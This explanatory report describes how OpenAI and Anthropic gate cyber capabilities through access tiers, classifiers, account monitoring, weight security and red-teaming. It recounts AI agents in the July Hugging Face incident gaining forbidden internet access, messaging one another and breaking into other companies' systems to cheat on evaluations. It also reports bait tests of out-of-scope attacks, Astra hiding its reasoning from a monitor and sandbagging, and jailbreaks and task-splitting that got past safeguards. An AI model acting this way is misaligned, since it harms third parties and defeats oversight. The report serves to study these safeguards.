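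With Daybreak Blue, the model is the same, but the classifiers no longer block this kind of work. Whether the maintainer gets the proof of concept now depends mainly on Astra's own training, and Astra usually provides it. It may be less likely to help if the maintainer wants to attack the live shop, which holds real customers' orders. In August, OpenAI gave penetration testing of production systems (systems in live use) as an example of work that GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse even with Blue.

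Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. Individuals can't apply, so the maintainer's company would have to, and it would gain little over Blue for this one request. Red is more useful to the testers the company hires, who may want to combine the login flaw with others to find out how far an intruder could get.

A high access level doesn't guarantee an answer, because the choice of model also matters. OpenAI published responses to a request for a program that bypasses a Mac's protection for stored passwords. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with both standard and Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused even with Red access, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

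OpenAI has also changed the access level that some work requires. In the spring, its middle level covered tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches, and OpenAI reserved controlled proof-of-concept testing for its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. A Blue user with access to Astra can now do most of that testing on a general model.

### What the completion rates show

OpenAI measures these differences with completion rates, the share of test requests that a model carries out. For Astra, it reports separate rates for proof-of-concept work and authorised red-team work. A third set of requests covers more advanced work, including exploit chains, getting past login checks, and turning limited access to a machine into wider control.

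| Type of request | Model | Access | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 2.4% |
| Proof of concept | GPT-6 Astra | Blue | 92% |
| Authorised red-team work | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 7.4% |
| Authorised red-team work | GPT-6 Astra | Blue | 76.9% |
| Advanced | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| Advanced | GPT-5.6 Sol | Blue | 2.0% |
| Advanced | GPT-6 Astra | Blue | 3.5% |
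| Advanced | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Red | 57.3% |
| Advanced | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes an enormous difference to the first two kinds of work and hardly any to the third. The reason is that a request has to pass two barriers:

completion rate ≈ P(classifiers allow the request) × P(model agrees, given that they allow it)

If Blue simply removes the classifier blocks, the first probability becomes 1, and the Blue figure is how often Astra itself complies. For proof-of-concept work, that is 92%. The completion rate with standard access is 2.4%, so the classifiers must let through only about 2.6% of the requests that Astra would have carried out (0.024 ÷ 0.92). For red-team work, the share is about 9.6%.

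The second barrier, Sol's own refusals, stops 98% of advanced requests even when the classifiers are switched off. OpenAI can switch off a classifier for one account, but Sol's refusals come from its training, so OpenAI trained another model for these requests.

This arithmetic is reassuring about advanced requests, because someone on an ordinary account who evades the classifiers still faces a model that nearly always refuses, at least when the request is plain. Proof-of-concept work has much less protection behind the classifiers. If Astra complies as often with standard access as it does with Blue, anyone who evades the classifiers will usually get what they ask for. OpenAI has evidently decided to rely mainly on the classifiers here, which makes it easy to give defenders access but leaves little defence in depth.

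Blue can also frustrate testers, because a red-team exercise involves many requests. At a completion rate of 76.9%, only 27% of exercises with five requests would finish without a refusal if refusals were independent. In practice, refusals probably cluster, so some exercises would run smoothly while others would stop repeatedly at the same kind of step.

### Permission and skill

OpenAI built the test of advanced requests, shown in the last row of the table, to measure how often a model responds. A very capable model scores zero if it refuses, and a high score doesn't prove that the answers work. GPT-5.6-Cyber's score is nearly 50 times that of Sol with Blue, but this doesn't mean it is that much better at hacking.

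The gap is much smaller on tests of skill, and Sol sometimes scores higher. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol and gave it extra training in exploit development and vulnerability research. It beat Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, and was better at finding new flaws in open-source software and judging their severity. But Sol with Blue did best on the harder ExploitBench when each model had the standard limit of 300 turns, though doubling the limit narrowed its lead. Sol also scored higher on a test that combined finding flaws with writing them up. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports.

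Sol can therefore develop exploits well in a benchmark and still refuse nearly all the advanced requests in the completion test. Its refusals must depend partly on a request's wording and context. A security team needs a model that will both accept the task and do it well. A team that mainly needs clear vulnerability reports may be better off with Sol and Blue than with the specialised model.

Permission can still make a skilled team more productive. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, said in a testimonial for OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to solve problems that earlier models had failed to solve over several weeks. Atkinson credited better reasoning about exploits and said fewer unnecessary refusals helped researchers keep their momentum. We can't tell from a customer testimonial how much each factor contributed.

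OpenAI tried to separate capability from permission when it launched GPT-6 Cyber in November. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the company's claim that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". However, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Irregular judged the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. For shorter tasks, much of what a customer gains by moving from Astra to GPT-6 Cyber may therefore be permission to do work that Astra would refuse.

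### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic uses this arrangement for Fable and Mythos, which share an underlying model. At the launch in June, it lifted some of Fable 5's safeguards for Mythos 5. It first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds approved biology researchers to the list of early users and gives a single price for both models. Mythos customers therefore differed from Fable users in having Anthropic's approval, not in paying extra for a more capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that, of the next versions, Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

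If the web shop's maintainer sent the same request to Fable, the classifiers would probably flag it and pass it to Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives from Fable. The maintainer might get some help with a simple login flaw, but a request that needed Fable's full ability would fail even if Opus didn't refuse it. Mythos would handle the request itself if the maintainer's tier allowed the work.

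Mythos is close in design to Daybreak Blue, since in both cases the developer keeps the same model and relaxes the safeguards around it. Daybreak Red has no exact counterpart at Anthropic. The three tiers of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program set different limits on Mythos, whereas OpenAI trained its cyber models differently from the general models they came from.

Keeping one model means that Anthropic doesn't have to train a specialised version for each group of customers, and it avoids side effects such as GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. But Fable has all of Mythos's skill, so if someone gets past its classifiers, only the model's own training and any later monitoring can limit the damage. This helps to explain why Anthropic gave Fable such a wide safety margin and why the bypass that Amazon's researchers found was serious enough to lead to the model's temporary withdrawal.

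OpenAI still has this problem even though it has separate cyber models. Sol, which is available to the public with classifiers in place, matched or beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on some of the skill tests.

### How Daybreak changed between August and December

OpenAI's descriptions of Blue can seem to conflict because they were written at different times about different models. On 10 August, OpenAI wrote that Blue "removes those guardrails", meaning the system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests. This statement was about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. Blue still had safeguards, which the same announcement described as "tailored to authorized defensive security work", and users had to accept monitoring and restrictions on what they could do.

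Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, launched on 3 September with full production safeguards, and wider access began with a limited group. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI was not making all of Astra's cyber capabilities equally accessible. A defender who already had Blue could therefore use Sol with relaxed safeguards without automatically getting them on Astra.

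Riley reports that on 5 November OpenAI was extending early access to Astra through Blue to more organisations and to individual security researchers. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and it relaxes that model's safeguards only for users with Red.

The position in early December is therefore:

- Users with standard access get the general models with all their cyber safeguards.
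- Blue users get relaxed safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, and on GPT-6 Astra if OpenAI has included them in the wider release. Blue does not relax the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.
- Red users can have relaxed safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and can use the specialised cyber models that OpenAI has opened to them.

The newest model may be the wrong choice for a Blue user. For example, a maintainer who needs a proof of concept is probably more likely to get one from GPT-6 Astra than from its stronger successor.

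In August, OpenAI said that both Blue and Red were open to approved individuals as well as organisations. Now only organisations can apply for Red, so an independent researcher whose work goes beyond Blue needs an employer or client that has its own approval.

OpenAI seems to release each new, more dangerous model to a few verified users first, while widening access to the previous one. Riley reports that when GPT-6 Cyber went to selected Red customers in November, GPT-5.6-Cyber began opening to everyone in the tier. Google similarly launched Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first in September.

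This gives OpenAI time to find problems while few people are affected. It also means a security team has to check the combination of access level and model, and recheck it after each release.

### What stays in place after approval

OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks, both from users who misuse them and from models that misbehave, but it still considers wide access for defenders crucial. It therefore replaces some of the safeguards it removes at the point of request with other kinds of safeguards.

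One safeguard is the model's trained refusals. With Blue access, these still stop nearly all advanced requests and about a quarter of authorised red-team work. Red access reduces refusals much further, but GPT-5.6-Cyber still failed to complete 5% of the advanced requests. No access level permits work on systems the user isn't authorised to test.

Verified users are still monitored, in some respects more closely than before. Johnson reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, officials told reporters about additional identity and account checks, more monitoring for rule-breaking by the model, and more frequent check-ins from the model to OpenAI when someone requests high-risk work. For Astra, OpenAI runs its monitor for misaligned behaviour whenever an outside customer's model uses tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The monitor covers trustworthy customers too, because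 an honest user's agent can still misbehave.

Customers can add an automatic review in Codex, which examines actions that need elevated permissions before the agent carries them out and can block those with a significant risk of destruction. In August, OpenAI strongly encouraged, but did not require, Daybreak customers to switch to this mode from one that gave the agent full access. Organisations can also adapt the review policy to their work. This makes sense for a penetration tester whose normal work would look dangerous under a standard policy, but it means that how strict the check is depends on the customer.

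Monitoring users closely can cause disputes over their data. In late October, OpenAI began telling Blue members that it would use sessions from personal accounts "to improve our models", including to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. According to Johnson, the change would have applied even to users who had chosen not to share their data. Some members feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with their businesses.

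Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data to prevent abuse, since work in Daybreak is often higher-risk. That is reasonable, because records of real security work should help OpenAI distinguish a penetration test from a break-in. But the original message went further than this explanation, and it alarmed people whose cooperation the programme needs. A researcher who knows about an unfixed flaw in a client's system has good reason to care where the details end up.

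### Whether GPT-6 Cyber stays within scope

A more permissive model still needs to stay within the limits of a tester's authorisation. A tester with permission to attack a web shop may not be allowed to access the systems of the company that processes its payments, even if an agent finds a way in. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as able to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities "while staying within the scope that researchers set".

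OpenAI's agents had failed to do this in July, when they broke into Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI based a test called ExploitGym Honeypot on that incident. As in the company's earlier bait tests, the model gets a difficult task with tempting targets nearby, in this case supporting services that are easy to compromise. Attacking any of them counts as a scope violation.

Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added the safety instructions it uses in deployment, it observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

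The improvement over GPT-5.6-Cyber is large, but the observed rate of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because a limited number of runs can easily miss a rare failure. A result of 0.07% requires at least about 1,300 runs. If OpenAI did about 1,400 runs with the instructions and saw no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.2%, at a 95% confidence level. An organisation that runs thousands of agents should therefore expect an occasional violation and keep its agents isolated from systems they must not touch.

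The test may also overstate how well the model behaves. According to Johnson, OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace told reporters that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. This training is sensible, but passing a test based on the same incident is then weaker evidence of how the model would behave in unfamiliar situations. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra, which resisted temptation in OpenAI's earlier tests but did worse than its predecessors in the AI Security Institute's simulations. Independent tests with different temptations would therefore be more informative than repeating this one.

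OpenAI restricts which networks can reach GPT-6 Cyber and is widening access to the model in stages. Riley reports that the company said on 5 November it would give all Red customers access over the following weeks and create a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure.

Keeping an agent in scope protects against it going further than its user intended, but doesn't help if the user sets the wrong scope. If a rogue employee at an approved firm lists another company's servers as authorised targets, the model may attack them while following all its instructions. The model can't reliably check who owns the servers, so OpenAI has to monitor the account's activity for this kind of abuse.

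## Watching accounts and securing the model itself

Someone attacking another company's servers, whether an approved user or an intruder with an ordinary account, may never send a message that looks wrong by itself. Suppose a user asks what a web shop's login code does, asks the next day for help testing it, and a week later wants help sorting a file of customer records. Each request is harmless enough to answer, but together they could be signs of a theft. A classifier that checks only the latest message can't detect that pattern.

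To catch such operations, developers collect signals about accounts over time, though zero data retention makes this harder.

### Adding up weak signals

Several weak signals can be much more informative than one. In an example with invented numbers, one account in 10,000 belongs to an intruder. Each of several warning signs appears in 50% of intruders' accounts and 5% of other accounts, so each sign that appears multiplies the odds of an intruder by ten:

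| Independent warning signs | Chance that the account belongs to an intruder |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 50% |

About ten in eleven accounts with three signs still belong to honest users. Banning them would usually be a mistake, but monitoring them more closely would do them little harm. The signs aren't independent. A penetration tester who triggers one will probably trigger the others too, so the real chance of misuse rises more slowly than in the table.

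### From closer monitoring to a ban

When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may pass it to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a person. According to OpenAI's plan of December 2025, the decision takes account of severity, repeated behaviour and legal requirements. The company can then respond in several ways, depending on the product and the circumstances:

- monitor the account more closely
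- block more of its requests
- invite the user to apply for trusted access
- withdraw the most advanced cyber capabilities
- suspend or ban the account

Most of these steps are easy to reverse, which matters because many flagged users may be honest. OpenAI can also act on dual-use work that its policy would normally allow if the account shows signs of malicious intent or of steady escalation towards harm.

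OpenAI's system card for Astra doesn't give the thresholds, and publishing them would show attackers how much they could do unnoticed. It also doesn't say how many accounts OpenAI suspends or how often it later finds a suspension was mistaken. This makes it hard to judge how well this layer works, even though the other layers rely on it to stop persistent attackers.

### One bad user among thousands

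Many people use a model without having an account with its developer. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant to 10,000 programmers and runs it through OpenAI's API. To OpenAI, all their requests come from one customer. If one programmer tries to build exploit chains, OpenAI could cut off the company, but the other 9,999 would lose their assistant too.

To avoid this, the company can add a safety identifier to each request, a label that stands for one end user. OpenAI can then trace the suspicious requests to one person and restrict only that person. The label also makes the pattern easier to find, because it separates each person's requests from everyone else's.

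This depends on the company both sending the labels and checking its own users. If the banned programmer can sign up again with a new email address, they get a new label and a clean history.

OpenAI has a similar problem with its monitor for agents that exceed their instructions. Some API requests contain nothing that links them to earlier ones. The monitor can still send an alert about such a request, but it can't reconstruct the whole sequence or pause the conversation automatically.

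### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a pattern of activity exposed attackers whose individual requests had got past safeguards. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

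The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and gave Claude tasks that each looked acceptable in isolation. Claude's safety training didn't stop them, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At the peak, they were making thousands of requests, often several per second, according to Anthropic's summary. (The first version of the summary said "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day.)

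Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began developing a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Banning an account may warn the attackers that someone is watching, but leaving it open lets the attack continue. Anthropic's bans also came too late for the organisations the group had already broken into. The company didn't say when the group sent its first malicious request, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took.

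The most disputed claim was that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion campaign. Some outside security researchers doubted that the operation was so autonomous and complained that they had too little technical detail to check the claim.

They had good reasons to be sceptical. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the activity in Claude, and couldn't see any work the attackers did elsewhere. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that didn't work, so people had to check the results. The report named no victims and listed no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could look for in their logs. These objections concern how much Claude did on its own, and give little reason to doubt that the campaign took place.

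Anthropic has since tracked many more groups. Malpedia, a public database of research on malicious software, indexes Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026* under 37 group labels, compared with one for the November 2025 report. The newer report covers misuse in general, so 37 is not a count of cyberattacks. Better detection would also increase the number even if misuse stayed the same.

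### If someone steals the weights

Banning an account works only because the user needs the developer's servers to run the model. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it elsewhere, without any of the safeguards on the developer's service. The thief could also weaken the model's trained refusals, as people can with open-weight models.

Some internal versions would be even more useful to a thief than the public model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI explained that it sometimes tests models with reduced cyber refusals to measure their full ability. It also uses "helpful-only" versions in biology tests that the public model would refuse to complete.

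OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages, and limits who and what can reach them. Encryption makes a copied file useless without the key. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the company must also protect the computers that run it.

Limits on outgoing traffic make it harder to remove a large model. Suppose a model has 3 trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, and the network lets out no more than 100 megabits per second:

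3 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 240,000 seconds, or about 2.8 days

That gives a security team much more time to notice the theft than if the thief could copy everything in a few minutes. OpenAI says it has systems specifically to detect this kind of theft.

Model weights also need protection from employees, who may already have permission to use them. OpenAI has an insider-risk programme that identifies and investigates threats from insiders. It also isolates its riskier research networks so that a break-in at one point doesn't open a route to the internet or to other internal systems.

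OpenAI describes these protections only in outline, which is understandable because the details could help a thief. But this leaves outsiders unable to tell how hard its models' weights would be to steal, even though they can compare the models' refusal rates.

### The Hugging Face incident

Isolation is also meant to keep a model inside its test environment, but it failed to do so in July 2026. Containment is especially important in capability tests, which run with few other safeguards.

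OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's main account of the incident. On 8 July, OpenAI restarted cyber evaluations that included ExploitGym. The main model was an internal research model that the company never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks.

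Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They gained internet access that OpenAI hadn't given them and exchanged messages even though they were supposed to work separately. Some began looking for solutions on other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, where they had inferred the answers might be. By 12 July they had broken into several of Hugging Face's internal clusters.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Agents also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services.

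All this didn't raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating. Some had read the public description of ExploitGym and kept going to satisfy a second check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't use.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant these findings were. They had the known faults repaired, and the tests resumed. The company had systems for monitoring its models' reasoning but wasn't running them on these evaluations.

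Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came three days later. By then, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors after studying this incident, and a known attack is easier to recognise than a new one. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards it used on its public models at the time would have prevented the incident.

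OpenAI let outsiders investigate. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at the company. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them. The investigators said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report noted it.

However, the investigation focused on 7 to 13 July, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for this limit. The limit makes sense for a study of how the agents behaved during the attack, but the public still depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed in May and the later compromise of its research cluster.

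*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), published by the office of US Representative Ted Lieu, mentions incidents similar to OpenAI's involving models from Anthropic and Meta. Meta said that one of its models had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test. A developer that sends a powerful model to outside testers therefore has to consider the testers' security too. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would give its testing partners recommended security controls for riskier work.

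### The pause and the new controls

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model and restricted researchers' access to it. The company also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could safely resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The company says it restarted that run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements, while some smaller experiments remained on hold.

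Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development for safety reasons. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI was also preparing for Astra, which had not been involved in the attack.

The new rules require stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. OpenAI redesigned its network controls so that compromising one program or service should not be enough to reach the internet. It removed some potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced standing permissions, and began using its own models to test the barriers with simulated attacks.

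OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. For Astra, the monitoring covers all internal tool use. The system first checks the model's internal activations at every token, then passes possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

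OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could keep working for up to an hour after the system first detects a problem, long enough to take 3,600 actions at one per second. OpenAI eventually wants the system to shut down severe cases by itself.

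Astra may be harder to monitor than earlier models because it has more control over the reasoning it writes down. In one test, OpenAI instructed it to attack an off-limits target and told it that a monitor could see only its written reasoning. Astra then wrote down much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack. This supports OpenAI's decision to monitor both reasoning and actions, though some kinds of misbehaviour leave less obvious traces. In other tests, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, and the company's monitors often missed it.

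### Testing models with an off-limits target

The incident also led to the bait test in which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked off-limits targets in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI chose some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second answer in the supporting infrastructure. The models worked at maximum reasoning effort in a simulated environment, and none of the cyber safeguards used in OpenAI's products could block them.

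Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases, so in nearly all the others it failed without taking the shortcut. OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version that included more models:

| Model | Attacked the off-limits target |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

Sol's attacks usually worked. It obtained the planted answer in 53% of all cases.

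These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that would tempt a model to cheat. Its product safeguards also matter. In a related evaluation, the usual ChatGPT instructions and software reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

The difference between the two generations is still striking. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on tests of this kind, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If so, that training carried over to a new situation. But the test had only two planted services, and Astra's written reasoning often included the possibility that the task was deliberately impossible. A model may behave better when its reasoning treats a task as a possible test.

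The AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result when it gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra went after targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, this fell to 2 in 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. It might therefore be more careful with real systems, but the institute couldn't establish this. Even at the lower rate, an evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, like the one in July, could produce dozens of attacks.

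## How outside experts test the safeguards

Developers hire outside red teams to attack a model together with its classifiers and other protections, because safeguards that stop the people who designed them may not stop someone who thinks differently. These tests measure how hard it is for an unauthorised person to use the model's hacking skill, whereas Irregular's tests of Astra measured how well the model could hack.

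### What the testers of GPT-6 Astra could see

Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks in Astra. OpenAI gave them a testing interface that showed the blocking decisions at different stages, so they could tell whether the model had declined a request or a classifier had blocked it, which customers often can't. If the model agreed to help and a later check stopped the answer, the testers knew which safeguard to work on next. OpenAI calls this grey-box access because the testers see more than a customer but less than the company's own staff.

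OpenAI has worked with outside testing firms over several launches, so they know its policies and can refine their methods from one model to the next. The firms combine human testers with automated tools. OpenAI asks them for the full record of an attack so that its engineers can reproduce it and fix the weakness. It tracks each fix while testing continues.

To judge how severe a jailbreak is, OpenAI first measures how much prohibited help it produces. If it produces any, OpenAI then measures how much ability the model has lost, because a jailbreak can also make the model less capable.

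Suppose a model can solve all 20 tasks in a set when nothing blocks it. With one jailbreak, the model accepts all 20 tasks but solves only 2. With another, it accepts 12 and solves all 12. Someone who only counted refusals would rate the first jailbreak as more dangerous, but an attacker would much prefer the second.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI screens jailbreaks with a small part of ExploitBench, then uses the full benchmark to measure how much ability the model loses when jailbroken. This saves computing power. But every flaw in ExploitBench comes from the same part of the Chrome browser, so the tests might miss a jailbreak that unlocked a different kind of help, such as moving through a company's network. The suspected contamination could also make a jailbreak look more useful than it would be against unfamiliar flaws.

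### What the outside teams missed or never saw

The four organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own testers did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, and the company then added mitigations. The testers also retried cyber jailbreaks from earlier reports and systematic variations of known attacks, but none of these produced a successful exploit on the benchmark.

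OpenAI's testers had big advantages. Much of their work drew on Astra's written reasoning and the internal policies behind the safeguards, which outsiders can't see. They also ran a large automated search. One measured part of it used about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 1,000 A100 chips running for more than eight days. That figure covers only the computing power for Astra's responses, not for the models used to attack it.

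The two results are compatible. OpenAI doesn't say whether the jailbreaks from its own search would have met the severity criteria, so the outside teams may not have missed anything serious. It also doesn't say whether the teams tested Astra before or after OpenAI added the mitigations. If they tested it afterwards, their lack of success is partly a sign that the mitigations worked.

Together, the results are reasonable evidence that serious jailbreaks of Astra were hard to find at launch, even for skilled people who could see which layer had stopped them. However, a search with more information and computing power found new ones, so the results do little to show that none remained.

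It is also unclear how hard the jailbreaks were to find. Cunningham and colleagues published the number of attempts their testers made, so readers could work out a rate. OpenAI didn't publish that number for the four organisations, or say how many jailbreaks its own search found, so outsiders can't estimate how much effort it takes to find one.

Outside tests can also measure how often safeguards block honest users. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, did this for Astra's biology safeguards. The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%. A similar test for cybersecurity would be very useful to defenders.

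### What government testers have found

Britain's AI Security Institute tests safeguards as well as capabilities. In April 2026 its red team looked for weaknesses in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The Decoder reports that the team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns.

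OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it had deployed prevented the institute from checking whether the final setup was effective. The public therefore doesn't know whether the updates fixed the safeguards that experts had broken. A criminal might have needed longer than six hours, since OpenAI can suspend the account of someone who keeps trying.

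The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. At that ratio, a jailbreak that once took one working day would take about two months. But the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Good safeguards make attacks slower and more difficult, which gives the developer more time to notice them, but a determined expert will probably get through eventually.

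A new attack method that the institute developed in February 2026 made jailbreaks easier to find again, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the American think tank CNAS. Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 recorded that the institute had jailbroken the model in single exchanges within hours. The institute extended the jailbreak to longer agent tasks within days.

Anthropic nevertheless wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked only for a limited range of requests. But a narrow jailbreak that works throughout a long agent task may be more useful to an attacker than a broad one that produces only single answers.

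Some of this testing continues between launches. OpenAI calls the institute's work on the company's safeguards against biological misuse an ongoing collaboration. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the US Department of Commerce, which in June 2026 took much more drastic action against a model whose safeguards had failed.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

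Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

People at Amazon then spoke to officials in Washington. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* says it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass.

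He didn't persuade them, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

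Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

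The government cited national security. Officials said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and according to CNAS they acted after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access. A source familiar with Anthropic, however, told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a threat to national security. Amodei's calls show that the two sides had been talking, but they may have understood the urgency of the matter differently.

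There was a case for acting quickly. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic said could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If the bypass had given users that full ability, even a few days of public access could have caused serious harm. A suspension was also easy to reverse, unlike the release of an exploit.

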